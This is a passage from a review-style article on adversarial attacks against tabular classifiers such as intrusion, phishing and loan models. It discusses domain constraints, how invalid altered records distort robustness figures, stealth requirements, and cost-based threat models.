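| Decision tree | 38.0 | 2.4 | 37.0 | 23.3 | 32.8 | 23.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.4 | 0.9 | 35.4 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 25.8 |
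| Convolutional network | 54.4 | 0.2 | 23.8 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 1.9 |

PGD lost nearly all of its effect, while JSMA and C&W kept much more of theirs on the first two models. However, JSMA's severity against the nearest-neighbours model rose after filtering. Removing records can't increase the number of successes, so either severity is a share of the remaining records, or the conversion to whole numbers changed some records. The figures before and after filtering therefore don't describe the same records. After filtering, PGD, BIM and DeepFool also have oddly identical severities on each of the four models that aren't neural networks, perhaps because the surviving records contained little of what each attack had changed.

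The 80.3% is somewhat uncertain because the paper describes its filter in two ways, which could give very different shares of invalid records. In the text, the filter rounds values to the nearest whole number. In the printed algorithm, it "casts" them to integers, which in Python normally means dropping the decimals. Suppose a small FGSM step changes a TCP connection's three protocol columns (TCP, UDP and ICMP) from 1, 0 and 0 to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Rounding restores the original protocol, so the record can pass. Dropping the decimals sets all three columns to 0, so the record has no protocol and fails.

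The algorithm also accepts only TCP records, so if the researchers ran it on UDP and ICMP records too, they counted genuine kinds of traffic as invalid. It doesn't check the arithmetic between numerical columns, so a record whose rates contradict its counts can pass. These errors bias the count of invalid records in opposite directions, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which is larger.

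The broad finding is still believable because tests with other rules and data support it. In Simonetto and colleagues' 2021 experiments, every loan and botnet record that PGD altered broke the rules. When Sheatsley and colleagues attacked phishing pages, three quarters of PGD's outputs broke the rules.

### Why changing every feature breaks more rules

A record that breaks even one rule is invalid. For example, a record might have 40 features, of which 20 are free, meaning they appear in no rule, and the other 20 form ten pairs whose two values must always be equal. An attack that changes one feature at random leaves the record valid half of the time, because half of the features are free. If it changes two random features, the chance that both are free is 20/40 × 19/39, or 24%. For three features, the chance that all are free is 12%.

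Now suppose that an attack moves all 40 features by the same distance, each one up or down. A pair stays equal only if both of its features move in the same direction. If independent coin tosses decided the directions, all ten pairs would stay equal in one case out of 1,024. Real attacks don't choose directions or features at random, but an attack that changes every feature has to satisfy every rule at once. The results on phishing pages fit this explanation, since the attack that changed one influential feature at a time broke the rules far less often than PGD.

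An attack that makes only small changes, even to many features, will often stay within limits such as the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts. This may be one reason C&W had the lowest share of invalid records. But even a small mismatch violates an equation, unless the check allows some tolerance or rounds the values first.

### How many studies take the rules into account

In their review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues recorded which practical requirements each study had built into its attack or its evaluation:

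| Requirement | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Feasibility in any form | 44 |
| Types and ranges of single features | 38 |
| Features that the attacker cannot change | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| All three of these kinds of rule | 13 |
| Plausibility | 11 |

Most researchers who design attacks on tables therefore know about the problem, but only a quarter of the studies deal with all three kinds of rule. Ranges are easy to respect, but relations take more work. Researchers wrote the relations by hand in 14 of the studies and extracted them at least partly by algorithm in another five.

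The figure of 28 is generous because it includes studies that never state a rule. Thirteen studies relied at least partly on a method that should preserve relations without having them specified, usually a generative model trained on real records. Only 19 enforced relations explicitly, so about nine must have relied on the implicit approach alone. That approach is unreliable. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding by Stoian and colleagues that up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules, even though the records were not meant to fool a classifier.

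The count for plausibility is also generous, because two of the 11 studies took plausibility to mean only that values were rounded to whole numbers and stayed between a minimum and a maximum. A record can meet both conditions and still look abnormal to a knowledgeable person.

The review covers only papers that propose a new attack on tabular data. It leaves out studies that test models with established attacks such as PGD. Those studies may well neglect domain constraints more often, because the standard versions of such attacks don't enforce them. The review also leaves out attacks that alter a real object before a program computes its features, which automatically avo. many invalid records. The figure of 44 out of 53 therefore applies only to papers that propose new attacks on tabular data, not to robustness testing in general.

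### Unconstrained tests in 2026

Researchers still publish tests that ignore domain constraints, though some now say so openly. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) ran five attacks, none of which enforced validity rules, on models for four security datasets, one of phishing pages and three of network traffic. They acknowledge that some network features follow from others and that unconstrained changes can produce records that no real flow could generate, but they leave the remedy to future work.

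The set-up makes some violations unavoidable. The attacks could change each feature by at most 0.3 standard deviations. A column of 0s and 1s has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its values can change by at most 0.15. That is too little to turn a 0 into a 1, so any change to such a column makes the record invalid. The paper describes its 48 phishing features as having two or three possible values. Rajhans and Khawarev argue that unconstrained changes are reasonable for phishing because the attacker builds the page and controls most of its features, but even an attacker who controls every feature cannot build a page on which a yes-or-no feature is 0.15.

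One of the traffic datasets has a similar problem. The researchers replaced protocol names with numbers, so an attack can move a record to a value between two protocols that happen to have neighbouring numbers.

One attack cut the accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used model made of many decision trees, on the phishing data from 0.98 to an average of 0.36 across perturbation sizes. With changes like these, the drop doesn't measure what a phisher could achieve. ZOO hardly affected XGBoost, and this result holds whether or not the records are valid. The model's output is flat almost everywhere, so ZOO has no gradient to estimate. A tester who used only ZOO would have wrongly concluded that the model was robust.

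*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, from November 2026, has a similar caveat. Its evasion test treats all 75 features of one traffic dataset and all 114 of another as changeable, limited only by the perturbation budget and the range of values each feature takes in the sample. The paper calls the result "model-space vulnerability" and doesn't claim that an attacker could send the altered traffic.

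Other recent work does account for domain constraints. In *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study universal perturbations, which are single changes that an attacker works out in advance and applies to all traffic. They report that two earlier papers on such attacks against intrusion detectors ignored protocol rules, valid ranges and the arithmetic between features. Their own attack changes only features that a sender can modify and then recalculates the related features.

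This recalculation is essential for a universal perturbation. Suppose the attack adds 100 bytes to every flow. The rate of a 1,000-byte flow that lasts 2 seconds rises by 50 bytes per second, from 500 to 550, while the rate of a 1,000-byte flow that lasts 4 seconds rises by 25, from 250 to 275. Adding a fixed number to the rate column would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

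## Whether domain constraints make models harder to fool

Domain constraints could make a model harder to fool because they rule out many of the records that an attacker might otherwise use. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the constraints do not protect models, and in 2021 that they do. The two experiments used different attacks and different rules, and scored the results differently.

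### What follows from logic alone

Domain constraints can't raise the success rate of an attacker who can try every record within the perturbation budget. Any valid record that fools the model also belongs to the larger set that includes invalid records, so this attacker would find it without the constraints too.

Domain constraints may not lower an attack's success rate much, because the attacker needs only one record that works. Suppose that 1,000 altered versions of a loan application lie within the attacker's budget, 10 of them fool the model, and the rules leave 100 valid. If those 100 were chosen at random, they would include at least one of the 10 about 65% of the time. Rules that exclude nine tenths of the attacker's options would then protect only about a third of such applications. Real rules don't exclude records at random, so their effect could be larger or smaller, and only an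 experiment can show which.

No real attack tries every record, so an attack's success rate with valid records is only a lower limit on what the strongest possible attacker could achieve.

The argument also applies only when the same model is compared with and without domain constraints. It doesn't imply that a network detector is harder to fool than an image classifier, because the two have different features and learn from different data.

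### Network traffic against images

In the 2020 experiment, Sheatsley and colleagues made that second kind of comparison. They trained neural networks on two sets of network traffic, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, and two sets of images, one of handwritten digits and one of German traffic signs. Their white-box attack changed the most influential feature at each step and tried to move the input into a chosen class, which for malicious traffic was "benign".

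The rules for traffic were based mainly on the protocol. The researchers allowed a feature to appear with a protocol if the training data contained at least one example of the two together. When the attack changed a UDP flow's service to FTP, which runs only over TCP, a repair step changed the protocol to TCP and set every column that TCP flows don't use to 0.

The attack succeeded on more than 95% of inputs in both kinds of data. In one run on NSL-KDD, it changed about four of the 123 columns on average. The team also looked for a single change that would work on many records, and found that altering three features sometimes fooled the model on more than 80% of the test records. They attributed this partly to imbalances in the data. For instance, connections that used the chat service IRC were mostly benign, so switching a flow to IRC made it look harmless.

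These rules were loose, since they left 112 columns open to TCP flows and included no arithmetic between features. The detector was also weak. In the same run, it classified 2,532 of 6,416 malicious records as benign before the attack, which was tried only on the rest. The result shows that these rules did little to protect this detector, but it doesn't establish that constraints in general don't help.

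A further test limited the attacker to a random subset of NSL-KDD's 41 original features. The researchers used 317 malicious records that the model classified with high confidence and made more than 17 million attempts. The success rate began to fall once the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and it was still just under 50% with five. Because the subsets were random, some included features that a real intruder can't set, such as those that depend on the server's replies.

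### Accuracy regained by enforcing rules

Sheatsley and colleagues' 2021 experiment compared the same attacks with and without rules on NSL-KDD network traffic data, cut to 11 features, and a set of phishing pages with 10. They used Valiant's algorithm, at its loosest setting, to derive 5,330 rules for the traffic and 1,995 for the pages. They ran PGD and their own attack, which changes one feature at a time, and then used a solver to make the outputs valid. The solver could change at most a fifth of the features, or two in either dataset.

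Up to 82% of the adversarial examples PGD produced initially violated the domain constraints. Enforcing the constraints restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy, with the largest gain on the phishing pages. The researchers concluded that constrained domains are naturally more robust than images.

The scoring weakens that conclusion. On the phishing pages, the solver failed to repair about 40% of PGD's outputs, and the researchers counted each failure as a correct classification. That alone could account for the whole gain. The model did classify many of the repaired records correctly, but the repair could have overwritten the attack's changes, even if other valid adversarial examples existed nearby.

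The team also tried keeping the record valid at every step of the attack. The rules created small valid regions separated by invalid ones, which the team called "archipelagos", and the attack couldn't leave the region where it started. An attack that can pass through invalid records on its way to a valid one doesn't have this problem, so the result shows a weakness of moving in small valid steps.

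### A stronger attack under the same kind of rules

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the 2021 paper's results were due to the attacks it used. They took the same 10 phishing features, mined rules with Valiant's algorithm at the same loose setting, and ran CaFA, which adapts its steps to each type of feature and lets the solver change as few features as possible. CaFA produced a valid record that fooled the model in 87.6% of cases, compared with a best figure of 60.0% in the 2021 paper.

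The comparison isn't exact, because Ben-Tov and colleagues copied the 60.0% from the earlier paper, whose code wasn't public. When they tried to rebuild the 2021 version of PGD, it reached only 32.4%. When they tuned PGD and added a solver, it reached 67.1%. Measured success therefore ranged from about a third to almost nine tenths on the same dataset with the same kind of rules. CaFA did about as well under Valiant's rules on two other datasets, reaching 87.8% on the bank clients and 83.2% on census records used to predict income.

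| | 2020 experiment | 2021 experiment | CaFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Which features can occur with which protocol | Clauses from Valiant's algorithm | Clauses from Valiant's algorithm |
| Enforced | During the attack | After the attack | After the attack |
| Compared with | Attacks on images | The same attacks without rules | Earlier attacks under similar rules |
| Main result | Over 95% success | Up to 34% of accuracy restored | 87.6% success, against at most 60.0% |

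The 2021 paper treated failed attacks as evidence that the rules protect the model, but CaFA showed that a better attack avoids many of those failures. Because the rules were so loose, CaFA's success is weak evidence that attacks would also succeed under stricter ones.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran CaFA with denial constraints, which caught far more corrupted records in their tests. The next table compares the attack's success before and after they enforced these constraints. In both cases it kept to each feature's type and range.

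| Dataset | Fools the model, relations ignored | Fools the model and satisfies the relations | Genuine records that satisfy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 94.0% | 58.5% | 95.4% |
| Bank clients | 78.1% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| Census incomes | 87.5% | 32.4% | 84.7% |

Here the relations reduce the attack's success rate by 35 to 55 percentage points. A better attack would recover some of that loss, as would removing false rules, which must exist because up to 15% of genuine records fail the check. Adding true rules that the miner missed would reduce the success rate further.

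In a small test on real pages, the researchers took 11 phishing pages from a public archive and edited them by hand to match the altered records. About 55% of the pages then evaded the detector. For one of them, the researchers made the address one character longer, removed one digit from it and added an email function in code that never runs. In this test, the version of CaFA without denial constraints did just as well as long as it changed few features, so the mined relations didn't make the attack more realistic than keeping the number of changes low.

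### How scoring decides the answer

Suppose an attack produces 100 altered records, and 60 fool the model, but 45 of those 60 are invalid. An evaluator who ignores validity reports a success rate of 60%, while one who counts invalid records as failures reports 15%. If 25 of the 40 records that didn't fool the model are also invalid, an evaluator who deletes all invalid records first is left with 30, of which 15 fool the model, and reports 50%.

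None of these figures measures the model's vulnerability. An attack that takes the rules into account might find valid adversarial examples for 40 of the same 100 originals. Its success rate would then be 40%, which is lower than the 60% and much higher than the 15%.

Papers draw opposite conclusions about tests that ignore constraints because they count invalid records differently. Silva and colleagues warn that such tests can overestimate a model's vulnerability when impossible records count as successes. In TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues report that ignoring constraints overestimates robustness. Their benchmark replaces each invalid output with the original record and counts it as correctly classified, so most attempts by an attack that ignores constraints fail and the model looks safe.

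For models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore domain constraints and robustness to attacks that obey them. An evaluator therefore can't estimate robustness to realistic attacks by applying a fixed correction to results from unconstrained ones. The model that does best against unconstrained attacks may do badly against realistic ones.

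### Giving invalid records less weight

Silva and colleagues' tool AURORA gives less weight to an attack's results the further the altered records are from the originals. It measures this distance by combining the scaled changes in numerical features with the number of changed one-hot columns.

The tool first sets a threshold T, below which results keep their full weight:

T = 2C + the sum of the numerical features' median sizes.

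C is the number of categorical features. Each counts twice because switching a category changes two one-hot columns, one from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If x is the distance beyond the threshold, the weight is:

| Distance beyond the threshold | Weight |
|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1 |
| 0 < x ≤ T | 1 − 0.9x/T |
| x > T | T / (20(x − T/2)) |

Once the distance exceeds T, AURORA also adds a penalty for each encoding error, such as a flow with two protocols.

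Silva and colleagues tried the tool on an intrusion detector with four features, two of them categorical. HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's outputs, changed the detector's prediction for 81.8% of 1,000 records. The altered records had values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold 0 or 1. Their distance of 147.22 exceeded the threshold of 4.03 by 143.19, which gave a weight of about 0.0014 and an adjusted success rate of 0.12%.

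A version that repaired the categories after the attack changed 42.9% of predictions, and this rate counted in full. A2PM, an attack designed for such data, changed 89.2%. The strongest attack with valid categories thus fooled the model more often than HopSkipJump did with impossible values, so HopSkipJump's raw rate of 81.8% didn't overstate this model's vulnerability.

AURORA combines three measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the model scored 13 against the attacks adapted to tables and 73 against the unadapted ones. A tester who used only the unadapted attacks would have called it robust. The score of 73 also depends on impossible records, because AURORA adjusts only two of its measures for them. The third, the relative loss of accuracy, is not adjusted and accounts for nearly all of the 27 points the model lost.

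AURORA weights examples by their distance from the original, which is a crude substitute for checking whether they are valid. It can give full weight to an invalid flow that is half TCP and half UDP because the flow is close to the original, while a valid record that lies far away loses weight. The tool's list of errors covers only categories, and Silva and colleagues leave for future work any rules that link several features.

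### The same rules with different models

TabularBench runs one strong attack, CAA, on five types of neural network across five datasets. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack for models with ordinary training. These figures cover only the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as malicious programs or loan applications that the model should reject.

| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
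|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.8 → 94.1 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 96.0 → 0.0 |
| Loans | 69.5 → 7.9 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 67.4 → 0.4 |
| Windows programs | 95.0 → 94.0 | 95.0 → 94.0 | 95.0 → 95.0 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 99.0 → 97.0 |
| Phishing addresses | 93.6 → 8.9 | 94.4 → 10.8 | 92.5 → 49.5 | 93.3 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 11.0 |
| Intensive care | 75.5 → 45.9 | 77.5 → 60.9 | 72.3 → 50.3 | 77.7 → 50.3 | 79.8 → 5.3 |

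The figures in each row differ, which suggests that the protection constraints give depends on the model. On the botnet data, the same 360 rules apply to all five networks, yet TabTransformer loses no accuracy and TabNet loses all of it. On the loans, STG keeps most of its accuracy while RLN drops to zero. Before the attack, the networks in each row perform almost equally well, so ordinary accuracy doesn't show which are vulnerable.

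The Windows programs dataset is the only one on which every network resists the attack. The dataset's far-reaching rules may be the reason, but a search of 100 generations may also be too short for 24,222 features, as it was for RLN on the botnet data.

### Training on records that could not exist

The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. In TabularBench, it raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack on the loan data from 7.9% to 70.3%, and RLN's from 0.0% to 63.0%. VIME's rose only from 2.4% to 10.4%, and STG's accuracy on unaltered loans fell from 66.4% to 15.6%.

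Some of the gains are hard to interpret because each score measures accuracy on a single class. A model that rejected every loan would score 100% with or without an attack. After adversarial training, TabNet's accuracy on intensive care patients who didn't survive rose from 79.8% to 98.4%, but this may only mean that it now predicts death far more often.

Realistic adversarial examples are slow to produce in the quantities that training needs. Ben-Tov and colleagues note that using adversarial training to defend against CaFA would mean running the attack, with its slow solver, on every batch of training data. Examples that ignore domain constraints are faster to produce, and could replace realistic ones in training if they protected the model against realistic attacks.

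Training on adversarial examples that ignore domain constraints could, in principle, protect a model against realistic attacks. If the model classified every record within the budget correctly, including impossible ones, no valid record within that budget could fool it. Training never achieves this, because it covers only the examples that the training attack finds. If a realistic attack changes other features, or changes features by more than the budget allows, the training may not help against it.

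In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which are easier to produce, protects models against realistic attacks. They studied text classification, botnet detection and malware classification, and found that it can, but only under specific conditions. In Android experiments by Berger and colleagues, some detectors retrained on altered vectors gained no protection against altered apps. A defender who trains on unrealistic examples therefore still needs some realistic ones, at least to test the result.

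Training data can also be unrealistic without being adversarial. Simonetto and colleagues combined adversarial training with six ways of generating extra records. The simplest, Cutmix, takes two rows of the same class and mixes half of their features at random. In loan data, it could pair one borrower's loan amount with another's instalment, which breaks the annuity formula unless a later step repairs the row. Cutmix was still the best option in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, more often than generators designed to imitate real tables. In four combinations, adversarial training did better without any extra records.

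The extra records helped most under heavy attack. On the phishing addresses, when the attacker's budget was ten times the usual size, TabNet's accuracy fell to 0% with adversarial training alone but stayed above 40% with the extra records as well.

### Adding artificial constraints

If rules make attacks harder, a defender might add some. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest giving the model extra features that are complicated functions of the existing ones, though they didn't test this. The suggestion extends an idea from the 2021 paper that introduced C-PGD and MOEVA. The extra features are meant to create relations that a miner of denial constraints can't express, so that an attack like CaFA produces records that fail the check.

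For example, a lender could multiply the loan amount by the number of months, divide the product by 97 and store the remainder. For $10,000 over 36 months, the product is 360,000 and the remainder is 33. An attacker who cuts the amount to $9,500 should also change the remainder to 75. An attacker who doesn't know the formula will probably leave it at 33, and the lender can reject the record.

An attacker who knows the formula can fill in the 75. One who submits an ordinary application form doesn't need the formula, because the lender's software will compute the column. Every previously valid application still has exactly one correct remainder, so the new feature rules out none of the applications an attacker could already use. It therefore can't protect an existing model against the strongest attacker if the model's decisions stay the same.

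The new column can still make the search harder, because the remainder jumps when the amount changes slightly, so a gradient gives no useful direction. That might stop a gradient attack, but a search that tries complete applications and observes the model's outputs would avoid this problem. An evaluation could also exaggerate the benefit if its limit on the size of changes includes the new column, since a valid change might then exceed the limit only because the remainder moved. A fair test of the defence would give the attacker the formula, or let the lender's software fill in the column, and measure distance only on the features the applicant controls.

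### Tabular foundation models

The results so far mostly concern models trained for a single dataset. Tabular foundation models instead learn in advance from many synthetic tables. They classify new records by using labelled rows from the user's own data as context, without further training.

Djilani and colleagues ran CAA on two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, using the rules for loans, phishing addresses and intensive care. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, again for the class the attacker wants to escape. STG was the most resistant neural network overall.

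| Model | Loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost and far more vulnerable than STG. On the phishing addresses, raising the number of search rounds from 50 to 200 more than halved the foundation models' accuracy under attack.

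An attacker may not need access to a foundation model to fool it. Djilani and colleagues tested the foundation models on valid loan records that they had made to fool the VIME network. TabICL's accuracy fell to 8.8% and TabPFNv2's to 9.9%, about as low as when the attack targeted those models directly.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* uses random noise of the same maximum size as a control for each attack. Its attack on network traffic enforces no rules between features. On one dataset, the share of records on which TabICL's answer changed was 35 percentage points higher under the attack than under noise at the smallest budget, but only 0.6 points higher at the largest. Independent noise in dozens of related features almost certainly produces impossible traffic. A high success rate at the largest budget therefore mainly reflects how the model behaves on impossible inputs rather than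 the attacker's skill.

Djilani and colleagues also tested two defences. Adversarial training of the model's weights helped little. Replacing the rows in the context with adversarial versions, without changing the weights, worked better and raised accuracy under attack on the loan data from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. They report 81.5% for an STG network after adversarial training on the same data, but TabularBench reports 12.1% for that combination. The gap is so large that the two training runs must have produced very different models, so the 81.5% is a doubtful standard for judging the new defence until someone explains the difference.

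## Whether an attack has to be hidden

Nearly all the tests described so far held the attacker to a perturbation budget. For photographs, the usual reason is that somebody would notice a larger change. Whether that reason also applies to a loan application or a malicious program depends on who looks at the altered input and what they know.

### Hidden from whom, and when

Whether an attack is hidden depends on who is observing and what information they have at the time. When a borrower lowers the amount on a loan application, an officer who has only the new form sees an ordinary request, while a colleague who also has the old form sees the change.

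A limit on the size of the perturbation suits only the colleague, who knows the original input and can judge how far it has moved. The officer sees only the altered form and can judge only whether it looks normal. A small change can make the form look abnormal, and a large one can leave it looking normal. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a stated income that no longer fits the applicant's employment status or expenses, which an officer can spot without knowing the original income.

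Observers rarely have the original, because attackers usually send only the altered version. Sometimes no original exists. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) shows a spam image that the spammer composed from scratch to get past a filter.

Timing matters too. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a security company's detector that compared web pages with the pages of well-known brands. It blocked pages it classified with high confidence as imitations and queued doubtful ones for analysts. Users could still open the queued pages, so an analyst who recognised one as phishing may have been too late to protect its first visitors.

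### The argument for requiring stealth

The case for requiring stealth rests on three premises:

1. A person inspects the input.
2. That person can tell that something is wrong with it.
3. Their suspicion stops the attack.

People inspect the messages that get through a spam filter and can usually recognise an advertisement, but by then the spammer has already shown it to them, so the third premise fails. Phishing is different because the recipient has to believe the message. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied emails that had passed every security layer at five companies and were then identified and reported by recipients. All three premises hold for those recipients, but none of them needed an earlier version of the email for comparison.

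If an officer reviews a loan application, all three premises can hold, since the officer can refuse the loan or ask for payslips. The borrower then needs a plausible form and matching documents, but gains nothing by keeping the form close to an earlier draft that the officer never saw. If the lender decides automatically, there may be no person to deceive.

Nobody reads most files before they run, so the first premise fails when a malware scanner makes its decision. Analysts may study the file later, which gives the attacker a different reason to hide. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks "with no obvious watermarks". If every altered file carried the same trace, defenders could find it by comparing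 the attacks with one another, without needing the unaltered program, and learn to block them all.

Gilmer and colleagues discuss cameras that look for banned people while guards watch for covered faces and odd behaviour. At a border with such a system, a banned traveller could wear any disguise that passes for a real face. If an officer also checks passports, the disguise has to match the passport photograph, but the officer still doesn't know what the traveller looks like without it.

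The argument therefore supports requiring the input to be plausible in some of these settings, but it doesn't support requiring the change to be tiny in any of them.

### The case against a general requirement

Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by sorting attacks according to what the attacker is free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no person can detect | None that they found compelling |
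| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that looks like a real input | A disguise worn past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports finding no real product or service where the attacker would have to make an undetectable change. Being harder to notice can still help, for instance by letting an attack run for longer or making it easier to deny. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can often succeed with a visible one. When pirates stream a boxing match, the copyright holder's software has the original to compare with, yet the pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. The viewers don't mind,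 because they want the attack to succeed.

Gilmer and colleagues also examined the scenarios that other papers used to justify small perturbations. The best known is a stop sign with subtle markings that make a self-driving car misread it. Someone who wants the car to miss the sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A driver trying to avoid speeding fines has some reason to keep a number plate looking like the original, in case the police stop the car, but Gilmer and colleagues expect such a driver to prefer a spray that overexposes the camera's picture.

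They then tested a defence by Mądry and colleagues that was designed to resist small changes to pictures of handwritten digits. When they altered only the background, the digits stayed readable but the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the picture in a random direction also worked, and half of these attacks needed at most six attempts. Nobody has a motive to attack digit pictures, so the test is weak evidence about real attackers. But it shows that resistance to small changes may give no protection against large ones that leave the content intact.

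The broader claim is harder to establish because it rests on a search for examples, and one good counterexample would overturn it. Gilmer and colleagues allow that one may be found. Apruzzese and colleagues add that the 2018 paper mostly concerns image recognition and deep learning. Its criticism of the norm is still notable because Ian Goodfellow, who had helped popularize norm-bounded attacks, co-wrote it. According to the paper, he and his colleagues had intended these attacks as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate.

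### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and abuses, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from an attacker computing gradients. They also obtained data from a company whose phishing detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers had used for decades.

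A 2021 contest supports this. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and were the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of effort, because it leaves out the time a team spends.

Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones block attacks that rely on many attempts. Spammers may also have no immediate answer, and when one comes, they may not know which part of the system produced it. An algorithm that needs a quick reply to each of a thousand queries would work poorly against this system.

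This is good evidence that crude attacks work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones don't happen. The phishing samples came from pages the detector classified with low confidence, so the collection would have missed any attack that got a page classified as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. Public records are also sparse. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues could assemble only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds, even after collecting new ones. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still reported no concrete evidence of gradients being used in a real network intrusion, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

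Tests that use gradients can be informative even if no attacker computes them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, which is much the same search without the gradient. Such tests don't show a company whether anyone would attempt the attack. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that many threats are too unlikely to justify the cost of a robust model, or have a better remedy outside machine learning, but it also identifies cases where a robust model is necessary.

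### Limits in money instead of distance

If attackers choose the cheapest method that works, an evaluator could set a limit on the attacker's spending. Few researchers have tried to measure this spending. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences, and only three gave a cost in dollars.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose two such limits. Let x be the original record and x′ the altered one, which must still satisfy the domain constraints. The *cost bound* replaces the norm with c(x, x′), the price of turning one into the other:

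c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here ε is a sum of money. The *utility bound* also counts the gain g(x′), which is what the attacker earns if the attack succeeds, and requires a profit of at least τ:

g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.

Their prices for card fraud show how far cost and distance can diverge. They assume that faking a different type of device costs $0.10, using a new email domain costs $0.20, and obtaining a different type of payment card costs $20 on illegal marketplaces. Suppose a fraudster can fool the detector either by changing both the device and the email domain or by changing only the card:

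| Change | Features changed | Cost | Profit on a $15 payment | Profit on a $2,000 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device and email domain | 2 | $0.30 | $14.70 | $1,999.70 |
| Card type | 1 | $20.00 | −$5.00 | $1,980.00 |

Changing the card is the smaller perturbation under the L0 norm, but it costs about 67 times as much. A cost bound of $10 would rule it out for both payments, although a fraudster would spend $20 to steal $2,000. A utility bound with τ = $10 allows it for the large payment but not the small one.

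Kireev and colleagues suggest including the risk of discovery in the same calculation by subtracting the expected loss from the gain. If the bank's staff would stop 40% of the $2,000 payments made with a new device and email domain, the fraudster's expected profit falls from $1,999.70 to $1,199.70, so the attack is still worth attempting even though it is easy to notice. An attacker can therefore weigh stealth against other costs, rather than treat it as a condition that every attack must meet.

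The choice of limit also affects defences. In experiments on home loans, adversarial training against a fixed cost limit gave little protection from profit-seeking attackers, and at one setting it increased their profit. Training against a utility limit worked better because it concentrated on the most valuable applications, and it also helped against attackers with a fixed budget.

All of this depends on prices estimated from hypothetical scenarios. A defender doesn't need exact prices, since a model that resists attackers with low costs also resists those who have to pay more. But the defender must also estimate the attacker's gain, and underestimating it leaves valuable targets exposed. Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another, so their experiments don't show how well the method handles dependencies such as the annuity formula.

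Changes can also be scored by the time they take. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, assign one unit to a change that a phisher can make within a day, such as editing a page's links, and four to one that takes weeks, such as building up traffic. For each of 300 phishing records, they searched for the edits with the lowest total that would get it past each of four models. The median lowest total was 2 for every model, and between 82% and 96% of the edits were to just three features.

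Allagan and colleagues conclude that the features matter more than the type of model. They prove that if at least half of the detected pages can evade a model through a single edit of the lowest possible cost, the median cost can't exceed that minimum. This is true almost by definition, and how many pages can evade a model this way depends on the model. Their experiment is better evidence for the conclusion, since four quite different models had the same low-cost weakness.

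### Whether the true label must stay the same

Small perturbations are useful for testing even when stealth doesn't matter. To count a model's errors, a tester needs the correct label for each altered input, and a newly altered input has no label yet. If the change is small enough, the tester can assume that the original label still applies, but that assumption can fail when the change is large.

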